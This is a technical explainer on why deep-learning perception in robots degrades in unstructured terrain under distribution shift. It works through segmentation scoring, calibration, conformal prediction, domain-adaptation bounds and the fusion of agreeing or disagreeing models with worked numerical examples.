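# The Limits of Deep-Learning Perception for Robots in Unstructured Environments

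## What robot perception does and what can change around it

Robot perception is the software that turns readings from cameras and laser scanners into a description the robot can act on, covering where the ground is, what stands on it and what is moving. Deep neural networks trained on large numbers of labelled examples now do much of this work. Roads and warehouses make the task easier because they have lane markings, fixed layouts and standard objects. Forest trails, quarries, building sites and family kitchens have few such features, and engineers call them unstructured environments. A network used there regularly receives images unlike its training examples, which makes its output less accurate. The machine acting on that output may be a small legged robot or a full-size excavator.

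Robots that can cope with unstructured ground are in demand in construction, disaster response, forestry and defence, according to *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes most practical systems as building a local map, working out where the robot can go, then planning a path.

### From a camera frame to the wheels

Take a wheeled robot on a forest track whose camera delivers a frame of 640 by 480 pixels. A neural network receives the 307,200 pixels and assigns each one a class from a fixed list, such as grass, water or person. This task is semantic segmentation. For every pixel the network first computes one raw number z per class, and the softmax function then turns these into positive fractions that add up to 1:

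p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raw numbers of 4 for grass, 2 for water and 0 for person become fractions of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The class with the largest fraction, grass, is the answer, and 0.867 is the confidence score. The fractions cover only the listed classes, so if cable is not on the list, a fallen power cable still gets fractions for grass, water and person that add up to 1.

The next step turns classes into costs. *CATNAV* (2026), for example, multiplies each class's fraction by a risk value for that class and keeps the class with the largest product. With a risk of 0.1 for grass and 0.9 for water, the example pixel enters the map as water (0.105 against 0.087), unless the system's threshold for weak detections removes it first. A depth sensor supplies the distance for each pixel, which places it as a point in space, and the software collapses the points into a grid seen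 from above. The resulting map shows traversability, which is how safely and easily this particular robot can cross each patch of ground. In the system of Triest and colleagues, the grid is 100 m on a side with 40 cm cells, and each cell holds a cost and a maximum speed.

A planner then looks for a low-cost route through the grid. The planner in *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) generates many random variations on the current plan, simulates each with a simple motion model, and scores them by terrain cost, progress towards the goal and control effort. It combines the variations into a velocity command for a four-legged robot, giving the best-scoring ones the most weight, and then repeats the process. The traversability network in *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026)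 runs 4.8 times a second on the robots' own computers, so a robot moving at 2 m/s covers about 40 cm between updates.

Terrain labels, whether right or wrong, can change a robot's route. In a test from *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025), a planner that used only the shape of the ground cut diagonally across grass. When the same planner also used a network's terrain labels, it took a longer route entirely on asphalt.

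Some robots have no such map. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot arm whose single network converts camera images directly into movements. When something goes wrong, engineers have no intermediate labels or costs to inspect.

### What unstructured ground adds

Off-road terrain classes blend into one another. A track fades into mud and the mud into a puddle, and *GANav* (2021) lists puddles and even asphalt among the classes without clear boundaries. Human annotators have to choose where to draw each boundary, so part of any error measured near one is probably disagreement about where it belongs.

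Laser-measured shape can also mislead a robot, because tall grass reflects laser pulses much as a solid obstacle does. In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drove a four-wheeled Clearpath Warthog five times over a 1,277 m route that included 221 m of grass. Planning on laser geometry alone, the robot covered 12.3% of the grass by itself, and operators had to take over three times, each time for ground that it could have crossed. The researchers then added a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, to judge the blocked patches whenever the geometric planner found no path. With the VLM, the robot drove all of the grass unaided, though this took 13.8 minutes instead of 8.2. The test covered only one route and one sturdy vehicle. A lighter robot might get stuck in the same grass, and the asphalt-seeking planner above had good reason to avoid it.

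The things most dangerous for a robot to miss are often the rarest in its training data. *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (Mortimer, Hagmanns and colleagues, 2023) describes 10,000 pairs of images and laser scans, recorded from a converted car and labelled with 64 classes. Vegetation, terrain and sky account for almost 90% of the pixels, while water and riders hardly appear. *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 3D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (Zhang, 2025) reports that people make up between 0.03% and 0.84% of the points in laser data from this car and two other robots. A network can therefore fail to recognise a person lying in a ditch, even when the site has not changed since training, because it learned from so few examples.

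### Scoring the labels

The standard score for segmentation is intersection over union, or IoU. For one class it divides the pixels that the network found correctly by all pixels that either the network or the human annotator gave to that class. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the classes. Suppose an image of 100 pixels holds 90 of grass, 8 of water and 2 of a distant person:

| Class | True pixels | Found | Missed | Wrongly added | IoU |
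| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grass | 90 | 88 | 2 | 4 | 88/94 = 0.94 |
| Water | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Person | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0/2 = 0 |

The network labels 94% of the pixels correctly and has an mIoU of 0.51, but it misses the person entirely. Mean IoU reveals a failure on a small class that plain accuracy hides. It does not measure danger, so the score would still be 0.51 if the two missed pixels were fallen leaves. On a real benchmark, researchers add up the counts over the whole test set before dividing, so the score for a rare class can depend on a few images.

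### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is useful if it matches how often the model is right. A model is calibrated when, of all the answers it gives at 0.9, 90% are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) defines as follows: sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. In segmentation every pixel counts as a prediction. Here are 1,000 pixels in three bins:

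| Confidence | Pixels | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Share of pixels × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.33 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.070 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.085. The model is slightly underconfident in the lower bins and overconfident in the top one, and these errors do not cancel because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. The ECE would be the same even if all 105 confident mistakes were water. The number of bins is a choice, but *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found only small changes in ECE for most methods between 20 and 50 bins.

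Softmax scores are not calibrated by default. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that temperature scaling corrected this surprisingly well on most of the datasets tested. Temperature scaling divides all the raw numbers by a single constant before the softmax. Dividing by 2 lowers the example pixel's score for grass from 0.867 to 0.665 and leaves grass as the answer. Engineers choose the constant using labelled data, so it suits the conditions in which they collected that data. When conditions change, confidence often stays high even as accuracy falls.

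People use "confidence interval" loosely for several different things, including a confidence score, which is a single number attached to a single answer. A confidence interval is a range around an estimated quantity that reflects how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of data. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* reports 95% intervals around each measured expected calibration error (ECE), calculated by recomputing the ECE on random resamples. These intervals describe how precisely the test measured the model, not whether a given pixel is grass.

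A prediction set is a list of possible answers for one input, such as {grass, water}, built to contain the true one with a stated probability. The usual method is conformal prediction. An engineer takes, say, 999 labelled pixels, scores the model's error on each as 1 minus the fraction it gave the true class, and sorts the scores. For 90% coverage, the 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. If that is 0.90, every class with a fraction of at least 0.10 enters the set, and the example pixel gets {grass, water}. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the set contains the truth with at least the chosen probability on average over inputs, so coverage for people or for water alone can be lower. The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that the labelled pixels and the new one were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Pixels labelled in a meadow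 and a new frame from a quarry do not meet that condition.

Terminology in the literature adds to the confusion. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025) calls the 0-to-1 range of the scores "the confidence interval", and *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls prediction sets "confidence sets".

### Five things that can change

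Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Sinha and colleagues classify it by which part of the relation between an input x, such as an image, and its correct label y has changed.

A scene's appearance can change while the correct answers stay the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a delivery drone might fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Pedestrians look different in the dark, but the model should still identify them as pedestrians.

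Class frequencies can change too (label shift). Vegetation accounts for 66.65% of the laser points from the GOOSE car, whereas natural ground accounts for 55.95% of those from an excavator in Zhang's data. The two machines also carry different scanners, so label shift is not the only difference between them. But label shift matters even by itself, because a network learns how common each class is and relies on that when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose water is five times as likely as mud to look glossy. If the ground in training was 2% water and the rest mud, a glossy patch has about a 9% probability of being water. On a flooded site with 40% water, that probability rises to about 77%, but the network still outputs about 9%.

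Sometimes the correct label for the same image changes, which is called concept shift. Capezzuto and colleagues give the example of stairs. Recordings of a four-legged robot climbing them mark them as passable, but that label is wrong for a robot on wheels.

A new class is a kind of thing that was absent from the training data. The delivery drone may encounter a type of object its detector never learned, and at high speed one missed detection can make a collision unavoidable. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike anything in the training data.

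Finally, the camera or the robot's body can change. Hagmanns, Mortimer and colleagues (2024), in *Excavating in the Wild*, call this the platform gap. They tested a segmentation network trained on images from the GOOSE car on images from an excavator and a four-legged Spot robot, scoring it on broad categories. Its mIoU was 0.26 on the excavator and 0.44 on Spot, and further training on data from those robots raised the figures to 0.48 and 0.65. Some of the gap comes from the locations, since the new images were taken in quarries, landfills and construction sites as well as on ordinary off-road ground. Two of the excavator's cameras are the same model, with the same lens, as the car camera whose images were labelled. The mounting, which fills most of the view with ground, therefore probably matters more on the excavator than the optics.

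Real deployments combine these changes, which also last for many frames in a row. Training shuffles images from many trips and kinds of weather, while a robot on one trip usually gets one kind of weather.

### Four responses

Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) had already made many of these points in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, which wrote up the arguments of a 2016 workshop. They argued that mistakes have worse consequences in robotic vision than in computer vision, because robotic vision turns images into actions rather than information. They described six levels of ability. At level 0, where they placed the best object detectors of the day, a system knows only its training classes and gives uncalibrated scores. Level 1 requires calibrated scores, and level 2 requires recognising that an object belongs to no known class. At level 3 the system learns new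 examples of known classes, and at level 4 it learns entirely new classes, with a person supplying the labelled examples in both cases. At level 5 it picks the most useful examples itself. They also argued that robots did worse than benchmark scores promised because a benchmark is a fixed collection and robots keep encountering things outside it. As a remedy, they proposed varying rotation, scale, lighting or background step by step until recognition fails, as psychologists do with human vision.

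Engineers now propose four main ways to cope with these limits. One is to train on larger and more varied data, including simulated scenes with randomly varied conditions. Sinha and colleagues report that this is often what helps most on unfamiliar data. The current version of this approach is the foundation model, a large model pretrained on very broad data and reused for many tasks. In *Foundation Models in Robotics*, Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) write that such models transfer better between environments and robot bodies, but that they respond slowly, are weakly grounded in physics and can fail in unforeseen ways. Even a very large dataset may not include the particular site where the robot ends up.

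A second response is to accept that failures will happen and have the robot detect trouble, then stop or fall back on something simpler. Jiao and colleagues' robot does a version of this when it switches from geometry to the VLM and then to a human operator. Sinha and colleagues point out that stopping has its own risks, since a drone that lands because its vision has failed could land on a busy road. To detect trouble, the robot also needs a warning signal that changes when accuracy drops, and a confidence score may not.

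The robot can also adapt on site. In test-time adaptation, the model updates itself during use from the unlabelled images it receives. In on-site learning, part of the model trains where the robot works, with labels from the robot's own experience or from people. Robots have used on-site learning in the field. Both methods train the model on data from the environment where it had trouble, but test-time adaptation has no external check on whether an update made the model worse.

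The last option is to restrict where the robot works. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes a system by Gurău and colleagues that records how well a robot detects pedestrians at each location. When the robot returns to a location, the system weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of a human takeover, then lets the robot act autonomously or hands control to a person. This works only when a person is available to take over. Gurău and colleagues extended the system to new places that look like recorded ones, but this brings back the original difficulty, because the detector can perform differently in two places that look alike.

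## What theory says about models outside their training conditions

### How a network learns the wrong cue

Suppose a network has to classify each pixel in images of a forest track as drivable or not drivable, with half the pixels in each class. In the training images, all taken in summer, colour gives the correct label for 95% of pixels and the shape of the surface does so for 90%, and the two cues' errors are independent. The network learns to follow colour even though it has access to both cues, because colour is right 68% of the time when they conflict.

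When leaves cover the track, colour agrees with the label on 40% of pixels, and the network's accuracy falls from 95% to 40%. Shape still agrees on 90%, so the training data already supported a rule that would have kept working in autumn.

| | Summer | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the colour rule | 95% | 40% |
| Accuracy of the shape rule | 90% | 90% |
| Pixels where the cues conflict | 14% | 58% |
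| Average confidence of a network using both | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Confidence drops much less than accuracy. A network that weighs both cues correctly for summer gives a confidence score of 0.994 where they agree and 0.679 where they conflict. The cues conflict more often in autumn, which lowers the average confidence to 0.81, about twice the accuracy. A network that had learned colour alone would still average 0.95.

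*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images of the same kind cannot distinguish between these rules. A robot team that trains on summer images and sets some aside for testing has the same problem.

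Collecting more data helps only if the new data break the link between the cue and the label. With another million summer images, colour would still agree with the label on 95% of pixels. If half the training images came from autumn, that figure would fall to 67.5%, and shape would be the better predictor. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets keep many shortcuts because the links are often natural. Most cows, for example, do stand on grass. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot arm that recognises cooking items by the kitchen behind them and then fails on a pan lying on a sofa. Two networks can also learn different shortcuts, which is one reason their predictions can disagree.

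### A bound on the error in new conditions

The best-known attempt to say how badly a model can do elsewhere comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training conditions the source and the new conditions the target. For problems with two classes they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

Source error is how often the model is wrong under training conditions, which an engineer can measure on labelled images held back from training. The divergence d measures how much the source and target inputs differ for the kind of model in use. Any two models that the learner could have chosen disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions over all such pairs, and an engineer can estimate it without labels. The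 last term, λ, is the combined source and target error of the best joint model, the one for which that sum is lowest. If no single model does well in both conditions, λ is large and training on the source gives little reason to expect success on the target. With finite samples the bound has one more term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows.

In the forest example, suppose the learner could choose only between the colour rule and the shape rule. The two disagree on 14% of summer pixels and 58% of autumn pixels, so half the divergence is 0.44. The best joint model is the shape rule, with λ = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. For the colour rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.44 + 0.20 = 0.69, and the true autumn error is 0.60. For the shape rule, the bound is 0.10 + 0.44 + 0.20 = 0.74, and the true autumn error is 0.10. Both bounds are correct, but an engineer who chose the rule with the lower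 bound would pick the colour rule, which has the much higher autumn error.

The bound is even weaker for real networks because they are so flexible. Summer and autumn images are easy to tell apart, so the possible networks include two that agree on every summer image and disagree on every autumn one. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound allows any error rate. Computing λ also requires labels from the new conditions, which the bound was meant to make unnecessary.

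Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds of this type and found that no paper had computed the full value of the bound it presented. They then computed four bounds for neural networks on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, using tasks built to satisfy the usual assumptions. All four exceeded 1, so they gave no information about the error rate. Some dropped below 1 when the researchers used part of the training data to choose the reference point for the analysis. The tightest bound that needed no target labels covered random variations of a network rather than one fixed network. It also requires knowing exactly how much more common each kind of image is in the new conditions, which a robot team entering an unfamiliar quarry would not know.

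Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtained tighter bounds by considering the error of a specific network. They train a simple second model, the critic, to agree with the network on source images and disagree with it as much as possible on target images. Their bound is the sum of the source error, the extra disagreement on target images, and a term for sample size. It relies on the assumption that the true labels differ from the network's predictions no more than the critic's predictions do.

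In tests on 11 image benchmarks, the bound held every time for networks trained without methods that deliberately make source and target data look alike, but it overestimated the true error by 28 percentage points on average. A less cautious version held in 99% of cases and was off by 15 points. These results improve on a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, but a robot with a true error of 5% might still be guaranteed only an error of at most 33%.

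The forest example breaks the assumption. A critic limited to colour and shape can do no better than copy the shape rule, which gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.44 = 0.49, below the true error of 0.60. The bound also depends on how well the critic is trained. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that training with a poor objective uncovers too little disagreement, so the bound looks tight but is wrong.

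### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, become highly confident on inputs that are nothing like their training data. A ReLU network replaces every negative intermediate number with zero and keeps the positive ones. Its output is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible inputs splits into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw number for each class is a linear function of the input.

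The proof multiplies an input by a growing factor α. Since there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, each raw number changes linearly with α, and so does the gap between the largest and the rest. If the raw number for grass is 2α and the one for water is α, the softmax confidence in grass is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Hein and colleagues showed that confidence approaches 1 for almost every starting input, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical coefficients in any region. Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With a temperature of 2, the confidence reaches 0.993 at α = 10 instead of α = 5.

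Camera pixels have a maximum value, so an image cannot be multiplied without limit, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images. Leaves on a track are also not "far away" in the theorem's sense. The result still removes one reason to trust these networks on robots, because nothing in their construction makes confidence fall as inputs grow stranger. Hein and colleagues proved that networks which score an input by its distance from stored examples do have this property, giving nearly equal fractions to all classes far from the data. For ReLU networks, they proposed training on noise images with equal fractions as the target. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that outweighs the real ones far from the data. Both remedies change the network itself, and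 neither is aimed at moderate changes such as the turn of a season.

### Why calibration does not carry over

The forest network is already calibrated for summer, so temperature scaling on summer images would leave its scores unchanged. No temperature can calibrate it for autumn, because its accuracy there is 0.4 and the top score of two classes never falls below 0.5. Rosenfeld and Garg found the same weakness on real image collections. They predicted each network's error from its average confidence, after temperature scaling on source data. The predicted error was at least as high as the true error in only 12% of cases. In the other cases, it was too low by about 12 percentage points on average.

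Prediction sets come with a proof, so it is easier to see where their guarantee fails. The earlier threshold was the 900th smallest of 999 error scores. If the new pixel is exchangeable with the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% probability of falling within the first 900. Because the proof relies on exchangeability, it doesn't cover a new pixel from a population whose scores tend to be higher.

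In the forest, a 90% set fitted in summer contains a single class for every pixel. That class is correct for 95% of summer pixels and 40% of autumn pixels. A 99% set contains both classes wherever the cues conflict, and it fails only where both cues are wrong, which happens on 0.5% of pixels in summer and 6% in autumn.

A robot's own behaviour can break exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers systems that use prediction sets to set safety margins. Changing the margins changes the control policy, and the new behaviour can change the data on which the guarantee depends. For example, a robot that starts to avoid dark patches will see more of whatever lies beside them.

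The standard repair applies under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its correct label. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) summarises the method, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. The engineer weights each labelled example by how much more common its kind of input is in the new conditions, then computes the threshold from the weighted scores. This restores the guarantee if the weights are known exactly.

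Even then, weighting reduces the effective number of labelled examples. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that the error in coverage scales as √((1 + χ²)/m), where m is the number of labelled examples and χ² measures the distance between old and new inputs. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so for a fixed score, no way of choosing the threshold does better on every problem. In the forest, the share of pixels with conflicting cues rises from 14% to 58%, which makes χ² about 1.6. The 999 labelled pixels are then about as useful as 380 would be without the shift.

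Weighting also fixes only part of the forest problem. It raises the autumn coverage of the 90% set from 40% to 94%, because the extra weight on conflicts makes the set include both classes there. Coverage of the 99% set stays at 94%, below its target. The covariate shift assumption fails for these two cues because colour was right in 68% of conflicts in summer but only 7% in autumn. A person looking at the whole image might still label every pixel as before. Breitholtz and Johansson warn that the assumption can hold for images but fail for the features a network extracts from them.

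### Two worlds with the same images

Unlabeled images from a new site, however many the robot collects, cannot guarantee that it adapts correctly. For example, two quarries could produce identical images of smooth brown ground, with firm wet clay in one and deep slurry in the other. Any method that learns from the images alone must behave the same way in both quarries, so it is wrong in at least one. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) proves the general result using one set of inputs whose labels are either all zero or all one.

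The same argument applies to deciding whether to adapt at all. In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) constructed two worlds with the same distribution of inputs. In one, adapting the model reduces its error from 0.56 to 0.25. In the other, adapting raises the error from 0.21 to 0.53. If the two worlds are equally likely, any rule that decides from the unlabelled evidence picks the worse action at least half the time.

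Prediction sets, which can list several possible classes instead of one, are also limited. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proved that a method without target labels can guarantee coverage for every possible labelling only if its sets average, in the worst case, at least (1 − α) times the number of classes, where α is the permitted failure rate. For the 64 classes of the GOOSE off-road dataset and 90% coverage, that is about 58 classes per pixel. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, reached a similar conclusion for sets that must be reliable for each class separately. Even unlimited unlabelled images from the new site do not determine the thresholds for such sets.

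### Assumptions that make learning possible again

All these proofs allow the correct labels to change in any way. Learning becomes possible when some changes are ruled out, but this result applies to a robot only if the excluded changes do not occur where it operates.

Covariate shift is the most popular assumption, but it is a weak one. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that it is not enough for learning, which also requires that the unlabelled inputs look similar in training and deployment and that some available model does well in both. They constructed pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, but weighting the training data helps greatly in one and does severe harm in the other. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can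 grow without limit as the space of possible inputs grows, although in some settings most of them can be unlabelled target examples.

Label shift, in which only the class frequencies change and each class keeps its appearance, is easier to handle because the new frequencies can often be estimated without labels. Suppose half of all water pixels look glossy and a tenth of mud pixels do. If a new site has only water and mud, and 26% of its pixels are glossy, the share of water w must satisfy 0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.26, so w is 40%. This method fails if water and mud are equally glossy. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives the general condition that no class's appearance may be a weighted mixture of the others'. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows class frequencies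 and inputs to change together, provided that only a few input features are involved.

Adapting a model under the wrong assumption about what has changed can be worse than not adapting it. Jhawar and Wang analysed a simple rule that moves the decision threshold to the average of the new readings. Suppose water gives readings around +2 and mud around −2, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold at 0, and the readings at a new site average +1. If the camera has added 1 to every reading, moving the threshold cuts the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. If the camera is unchanged but the site has 75% water, the same move raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%. The average is the same in both cases, though here the full distribution of readings would distinguish them.

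They also showed that small shifts are not worth correcting. In this example, if the shift is below roughly 2.24/√n, where n is the number of readings, the noise in the estimated average does more harm than the shift. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so the effective n is smaller than the number of frames. In the model of Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, a batch of 64 frames with fairly modest correlation carries as much information as 13 independent ones. The paper's guarantees on how fast a model recovers after a shift also require that the quantity it optimises without labels, such as the entropy of its own answers, changes in roughly the same direction as its true error, which the robot cannot check without labels.

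Other work from 2026 looks for alternatives to collecting a full set of new labels. Doula's method suits a robot that gets a new camera. The old and new cameras record the same scenes side by side, and a model learns to translate old images to look like the new camera's, so the old labels can be reused. The method then compares the network's uncertainty on translated and real images and subtracts the mismatch from the permitted failure rate. With a permitted failure rate of 10% and a measured mismatch of 4%, it calibrates for 94% coverage. If the mismatch exceeds 10%, the prediction sets become very large. The method still assumes that uncertainty tracks real difficulty, apart from a slack term that the user cannot observe.

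Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on labels predicted by the model itself. They prove a minimum coverage when each class's appearance changes by a bounded amount, but their prediction sets are larger. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) shows that a model whose confidence scores are calibrated within many overlapping subgroups stays calibrated under covariate shift if those subgroups can closely reproduce the weights. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports lower calibration error under simulated covariate shift.

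Labels from the site itself remove the need for such assumptions, and Han and colleagues worked out how many labels this takes. For 64 classes, 90% coverage in each, and 90% confidence that all the thresholds are valid, the minimum is 68 independent labelled examples per class, or 4,352 in total. With fewer, the method has to include the class in every set. Halving the error in the thresholds requires four times as many labels. Rare classes take the most labelling. People make up as little as 0.03% of the points in the GOOSE team's laser data, and at that share an annotator would have to label about 227,000 randomly chosen points to expect 68 of a person. Neighbouring points on one person are not independent, so the number needed is higher.

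### How large real shifts are

Engineers cannot derive the size of the shift from theory. The weighted guarantee requires χ², the domain-adaptation bound requires λ, and Doula's method requires the unobserved slack. Engineers can also train a model for the worst case within a chosen range of shifts, but Sinha and colleagues note that the right width for the range is often unclear. If the range is too narrow, the guarantee excludes conditions the robot will meet, and a range that is too wide may keep the robot from moving.

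The impossibility results don't predict real performance either, because they concern labellings that an adversary could have chosen. Rosenfeld and Garg observe that real labels are not chosen to defeat a particular network. If they were, accuracy in new places would be exactly zero. The 40% in the forest example is also invented. Measuring how often colour matches drivability on a real track in October would require labelled images from October.

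## Why equally confident models can contradict each other

A robot can detect some perception errors without labeled data from the site by comparing two of its own models. If one network labels the patch ahead as firm ground and another labels it as water, at least one of them is wrong. It is harder to tell which one, because both may give the same confidence score.

### Combining two scores

Suppose model A gives firm ground 0.9 and water 0.1, while model B gives water 0.9 and firm ground 0.1. The standard way to combine them is multiplication. In the textbook treatment by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, the belief after several measurements is proportional to the belief beforehand times the probability of each measurement. With two classes, the sum is easiest in odds:

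odds(firm, given A and B) = odds(firm, given A) × odds(firm, given B) ÷ odds(firm, beforehand)

Model A's score amounts to odds of 9 to 1 for firm ground, and model B's to odds of 1 to 9. If firm ground and water are equally common, the two scores cancel, leaving a 50% probability of firm ground.

That assumes both scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose engineers checked earlier predictions and found that at a score of 0.9, A was right 88% of the time and B only 60%. The odds are then 0.88/0.12 = 7.3 for firm ground from A and 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for water from B. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 4.9 to 1 for firm ground, or a probability of 83%.

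The 83% depends on how precisely the engineers have measured the 60%. If they measured it from 50 checks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%, and the combined figure could be anywhere from 90% down to 74%. The 83% also depends on how common water is. If water covers a fifth of the ground where the engineers did their checks, the odds beforehand are 4 to 1 for firm ground. Both accuracy figures already reflect those odds, so the engineers divide the combined odds by 4 to avoid counting them twice, which lowers the combined figure to 55%.

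The formula also assumes that the two models' errors are independent. For example, on patches that really are water, a mistake by A must not make a mistake by B more or less likely.

### Calibrated models that disagree

Calibrating each model, by temperature scaling or any other method, does not settle a disagreement. Suppose A gives firm ground 0.9 on 1,000 patches, B gives water 0.9 on 1,000 patches, and each is right on exactly 900. The two groups overlap in 100 patches, where the models contradict each other. Here are two sites that fit this description:

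| Patches | Number | Truly firm, site 1 | Truly firm, site 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gives firm ground 0.9, B gives water 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only A gives its 0.9 | 900 | 800 | 900 |
| Only B gives its 0.9 | 900 | 0 | 100 |

Both models are right on 900 of their 1,000 patches at both sites, yet the disputed patches are all firm ground at site 1 and all water at site 2. Any share in between is also possible. Calibration is an average over all 1,000 patches, so we can infer very little from it about a particular 100 of them. The odds formula gives 50% at both sites because it adds the assumption that the models' errors are independent.

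Calibration does limit how often the models can disagree. If both are calibrated, each is wrong on only 100 of its 1,000 patches. At least one model must be wrong whenever they contradict each other, so there can be at most 200 contradictions. If a robot's logs show 300, at least one model is right less often than its score implies. An engineer can run this check without labels, but it does not identify the faulty model.

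Finding out which model to believe requires labelling patches on which the models disagree. About 100 independent patches are enough to estimate the share that is firm to within 10 percentage points, but that estimate can go out of date. On the forest track, the odds formula correctly predicts how often colour is right in summer when it conflicts with shape. By autumn, colour is almost always wrong in these conflicts, yet a network that follows colour and one that follows shape would still give the same scores as before.

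### When the models agree

Now suppose both models assign firm ground a probability of 0.9. If their errors are independent, their odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If they always err on the same patches, the probability stays at 90%. The rows in between assume that the models succeed or fail together on a fixed share of patches and err independently on the rest. That share equals the correlation between their errors.

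| Correlation between errors | Accuracy when both give 0.9 to the same class | Mistakes per 1,000 agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.8% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 60 |
| 1 | 90.0% | 100 |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the number of mistakes. Two models on one robot can easily be more strongly correlated than that. They often share a backbone, the large part of a network that turns an image into features, with a small output layer for each task on top. If the backbone produces nearly the same features for wet clay and for slurry, neither output layer can tell them apart. Vision foundation models make shared backbones more likely, since engineers reuse them unchanged for many tasks. Two networks with separate backbones can still share training data, and a set of summer images can teach both to rely on colour.

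False agreement is most extreme in video. If a model assigns firm ground a probability of 0.9 in ten consecutive frames and the software treats the frames as independent, the combined odds of firm ground are 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion to 1. At 4.8 predictions a second, ten frames take about two seconds, during which the robot may be looking at the same glare on the same puddle. If a mistake in one frame would repeat in all ten, the probability of firm ground is still only 90%.

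In *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that a fusion rule cannot distinguish two readings of one image from readings of two separate images if it receives only the models' numerical outputs. Their system, PACT, therefore also takes a record of where each output came from. It groups outputs that share a source, keeps the smallest amount of evidence for each class within a group, and adds the results across groups.

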